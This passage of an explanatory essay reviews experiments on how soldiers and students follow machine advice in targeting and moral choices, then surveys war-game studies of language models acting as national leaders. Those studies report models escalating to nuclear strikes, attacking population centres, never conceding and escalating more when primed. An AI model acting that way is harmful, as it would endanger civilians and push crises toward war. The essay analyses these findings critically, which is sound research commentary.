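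One result does suggest good judgment by the cadets. The researchers told some participants that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others that testing was still under way. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, and cared little whether it was a person or an algorithm. Civilians responded almost the same way whichever description they were given. The advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but the cadets couldn't know that, and outside a laboratory it is sensible to consider how well an adviser has been tested.

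### Why the two results differ

Students in Holbrook's experiment gave up about half of their right answers when the machine contradicted them, while West Point cadets gave up about a tenth. Training may explain some of this difference, but the participants' ability to check the machine's answer probably matters more. Cadets who doubted the AI could compare the wing tips with the guide, whereas students who doubted the robot were looking at an unmarked photograph and had to rely on their memory of something that had flashed past.

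A third experiment supports this explanation, although its subject was medicine. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked 169 psychology students to judge whether images of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. Each image stayed on the screen beside the AI's advice. The fictitious AI was right about 50 of the 60 images and wrong about all ten of one kind. On those ten, students with the AI made 2.2 mistakes on average, and students without it made 0.7. Wrong advice therefore led to more mistakes even when people could see that it was wrong, but the students who received it still judged nearly eight in ten of those images correctly. They had no military training, which suggests that visible evidence protects untrained people too.

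In a second experiment, Vicente and Matute also found that people who had worked with the biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. If this happens to analysts, switching off a faulty military system will not immediately restore their earlier judgment.

The robot was also more insistent than the adviser at West Point. If a student kept to their first answer, the robot repeated its disagreement just before they decided whether to fire. The students also had no practice rounds with feedback that might have given them confidence in their own ability. Initial confidence was about 66% among students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed and about 49% among those who changed it.

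Real approval decisions can resemble either experiment. An officer with 20 seconds and a name on a list, as +972 Magazine's sources described in Gaza, has little more evidence than Holbrook's students had, and neither did the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. An analyst with a recent satellite image of a building is in the same position as the cadets. If the experiments' results differ mainly because of the evidence available, that supports rules specifying what an approver must check. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice. But their participants could take as long as they liked over their first answer and still abandoned it, so deliberation probably does not help much without evidence.

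None of these experiments tested the mistake that officials described after the strike on the school in Minab. Officials said staff had assumed the records were sound because the software had flagged no problems. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the gap. Their participants always received advice before they could change an answer, so nobody could miss a problem that the AI had not flagged.

### Advice about whose lives to risk

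A machine can also advise people who know who the civilians are. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months in a course with simulated command exercises. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet chose one of five ways to divide the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians.

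| Option | Who dies | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

After the cadets had chosen, the assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant killing all the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and the median moved from option 2 to option 3. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less protective.

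The robot changed the answers of 20 out of 41 cadets, and the human assistant changed those of 10 out of 21. The shares are almost identical, but with groups this small, chance could hide a real difference of more than 20 percentage points. The written explanations suggest that cadets regarded the two differently. One wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness," and others said they didn't trust a computer's morals. Their distrust may have been sincere, but cadets in the robot group still changed their answers about as often as those in the other group.

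The study had no group that answered the question three times without advice. Some people would change their answer anyway, on reflection or because being asked again makes them think their first answer was wrong. All the cadets also received the two recommendations in the same order. The quick swing back suggests that the first advice had not changed anybody's deeper values, and Tossell and colleagues warn against expecting a single prompt to have a lasting effect. But a brief effect could still influence an officer who approves a strike a minute after reading a recommendation.

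The result concerns the cadets' willingness to accept civilian deaths, not their ability to identify civilians, since the options stated how many civilians and soldiers would die. Their choice most resembles the one commanders in Gaza reportedly made about how many bystander deaths to accept for killing one militant. If software can influence that number, it can affect far more lives than a wrong identification does. The cadets' answers also show that some friction remained. Many rejected the first advice outright, reasoning that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians hadn't. One who moved only partway toward the advice wrote that killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

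### Orders, software and the feeling of responsibility

People who follow a machine's advice may feel less responsible for the outcome. Milgram gave a similar explanation for obedience, and psychologists have since found a way to test it by measuring the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. Asking people about it is unreliable because most people prefer to take credit and avoid blame, so researchers measure how people perceive time instead. When someone presses a key and hears a tone shortly afterwards, the gap seems shorter if they chose to press the key than if something made them press it. A longer perceived gap therefore indicates a weaker sense of agency.

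In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used this method in Belgium with pairs of volunteers who took turns giving each other electric shocks. Unlike Milgram's, the shocks were real and painful. In one condition, the person at the keyboard could choose whether to give a shock and earn a little money for it. In the other, the experimenter ordered them either to give a shock or not to. A tone sounded after every key press, and the person at the keyboard estimated the delay between the two.

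The first study compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets. Civilians perceived longer delays under orders than when they chose freely, so orders seem to have weakened their sense of agency. The cadets perceived about the same delay either way, because their estimates were long even when they chose freely. The second study compared 28 first-year cadets with 27 privates and 30 senior cadets who had about five years of officer training. The privates showed the same pattern as the first-year cadets, and the senior cadets resembled the civilians.

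Caspar and colleagues suggest that living under orders weakens the sense of agency, and that officer training restores it by making people accountable for what they and their subordinates do. This would mean that an army can train people to feel responsible, but the evidence is limited. The researchers compared different people at one time and did not follow the same people through training. They did check whether senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency only because cadets with a weaker one had left, but the first-year cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. The privates also had much less education than the senior cadets, and estimating a half-second interval is very different from deciding to kill.

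The Belgian studies can't show whether people with a stronger sense of agency are more likely to refuse an unlawful order, because almost nobody disobeyed. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a later brain-imaging study, examined people who did refuse. Officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even when they did so to benefit someone else, so a weak sense of agency doesn't rule out refusal.

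Belgian researchers have since used software in place of the officer who gave orders. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 cadets act as drone operators watching a radar-like screen. If the cadets left an enemy alone, he would kill five allied soldiers. If they attacked, they might hit allies nearby. When 20 allies had a 20% risk of being killed, the expected loss from attacking was four, so attacking was the better choice. At a 30% risk, the expected loss was six, so it was better to hold fire. The cadets made these decisions first with only the danger area marked, then with a scale that also showed the risk, and then with a recommendation on whether to attack.

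At the end of each part, participants rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100. The average fell from 84 with the least help to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. But the level of help made no significant difference to how often they attacked. Overall, they attacked in about 54% of the difficult cases. Their estimates of the delay before a tone didn't change with the level of help either.

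Salatino and colleagues had expected more attacks as the machine did more, but the design of the task made this unlikely. The software's rule favoured attacking in seven of the 15 combinations of allies and risk, holding fire in seven, and neither in one. A cadet who followed every recommendation would have attacked about half the time, as the cadets already did. The experiment was also a small pilot and could have missed a modest effect.

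The follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), fixed this by having cadets do a similar task with no AI, an aggressive AI and a conservative AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the difficult cases, and they felt less responsible with either AI than with none.

The cadets felt less responsible with both cautious and aggressive machines, which is a problem for the simple argument that people kill more readily when a machine makes them feel less responsible. The number of deaths would then depend more on how cautious the machine is set to be than on how the operator feels, and whoever configures the software chooses that setting. A military that wanted more restraint could choose a cautious setting, although the operators might still feel less responsible when the machine was wrong. Allies in the Belgian tasks were clearly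 marked, so the change was in the threshold for attacking, not in the ability to recognise a target.

### Language models in war games

In all of these experiments a person made the final decision. Other researchers have let language models decide, usually as national leaders in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, in which models acted for eight imaginary countries in games that began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. Summarising that study, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models tended to escalate suddenly, in some cases to nuclear weapons. None de-escalated over the course of a game, and their escalation followed no predictable pattern.

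We can only know whether this is worse than what people would do if people play the same game. *Human vs. machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, makes that comparison in simulated war games and reports that expert humans and language models behaved differently. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced the models they tested several times since.

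Later work found that escalation depends heavily on the choice of model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes a test of seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with open weights, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when the researchers told them to act for the United States. These differences make it hard to generalize about how readily AI would use force.

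The best-known recent study is Kenneth Payne's, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, at King's College London, matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, in seven kinds of crisis. Each turn, a model picked from a list of 30 options, which Payne had scored by severity:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Return to positions before the crisis | 0 |
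| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Announce that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" | 125 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1,000 |

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games (95%). Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives the same percentage for both nuclear strikes and nuclear "signalling". These are very different acts, since a government that announces it is considering nuclear weapons has killed nobody. Real governments have made such announcements.

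The 95% also means little without a baseline. Ten of the 30 options are nuclear in some way, if signals and threats count, so a player choosing at random would pick at least one of them within seven turns about 94% of the time. The models were not choosing at random, and they wrote about 780,000 words explaining their moves. But every game began in a nuclear crisis, and the models played each other, so the figure can't show that they were readier to use nuclear weapons than human players would have been.

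Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that GPT-5.2 was passive at first but became aggressive when the war game had a deadline. A developer who tested it only in open-ended games might have concluded that it was restrained. Its two all-out nuclear wars resulted from a rule that simulated accidents, not from a choice to go that far. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that no model made concessions when it was losing. That looks like a lack of restraint, although a model that treats the exercise as a game to win has no reason to concede. Axios reports that Claude won 67% of its games, but winning a game in which nobody dies is weak evidence of what a model would recommend to a real government.

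*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, play out a dispute between allies over control of Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions primed them with the idea of coercion. A commander or an official could presumably have the same effect by describing a crisis in threatening terms.

### Escalation is a different measurement

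These war games are relevant to whether a machine would help start or widen a war. They don't measure discrimination, because the models never had to work out who was a civilian. Journalists and campaigners still sometimes cite them as evidence that machines can't be trusted to choose targets.

In the Greenland game, escalation includes hostile rhetoric, economic pressure, military posturing and leaving an alliance. These acts don't target people, so a model with a high escalation rate may not have hurt anyone in the game.

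The most severe option in Payne's game is explicitly an attack on population centres. A model that picks it has chosen an attack that will kill civilians, rather than mistaking them for soldiers. The pilots around Kherson did the same if the UN commission is right. Better target recognition would not change either decision. Conversely, a model that always made peace would have a perfect record in these games but might still be very bad at telling a rifle from a shovel.

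The games don't strictly measure the threshold c either, because there is no known set of correct choices in a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some escalation may deter an attack, and some concessions may invite one. A model that escalated in 20 of 21 games could have a low threshold, or it could have been responding to opponents that were about to strike, since its opponents were other models that also escalated.

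Researchers could test a language model properly by giving it and a group of officers the same several hundred missile warnings, some real and some false, along with the sort of background information Petrov had. They could do the same with case files on people whom investigators later confirmed to be fighters or civilians. They would have to keep the outcomes out of the model's training data and exclude famous incidents like Petrov's, which any model would recognise.
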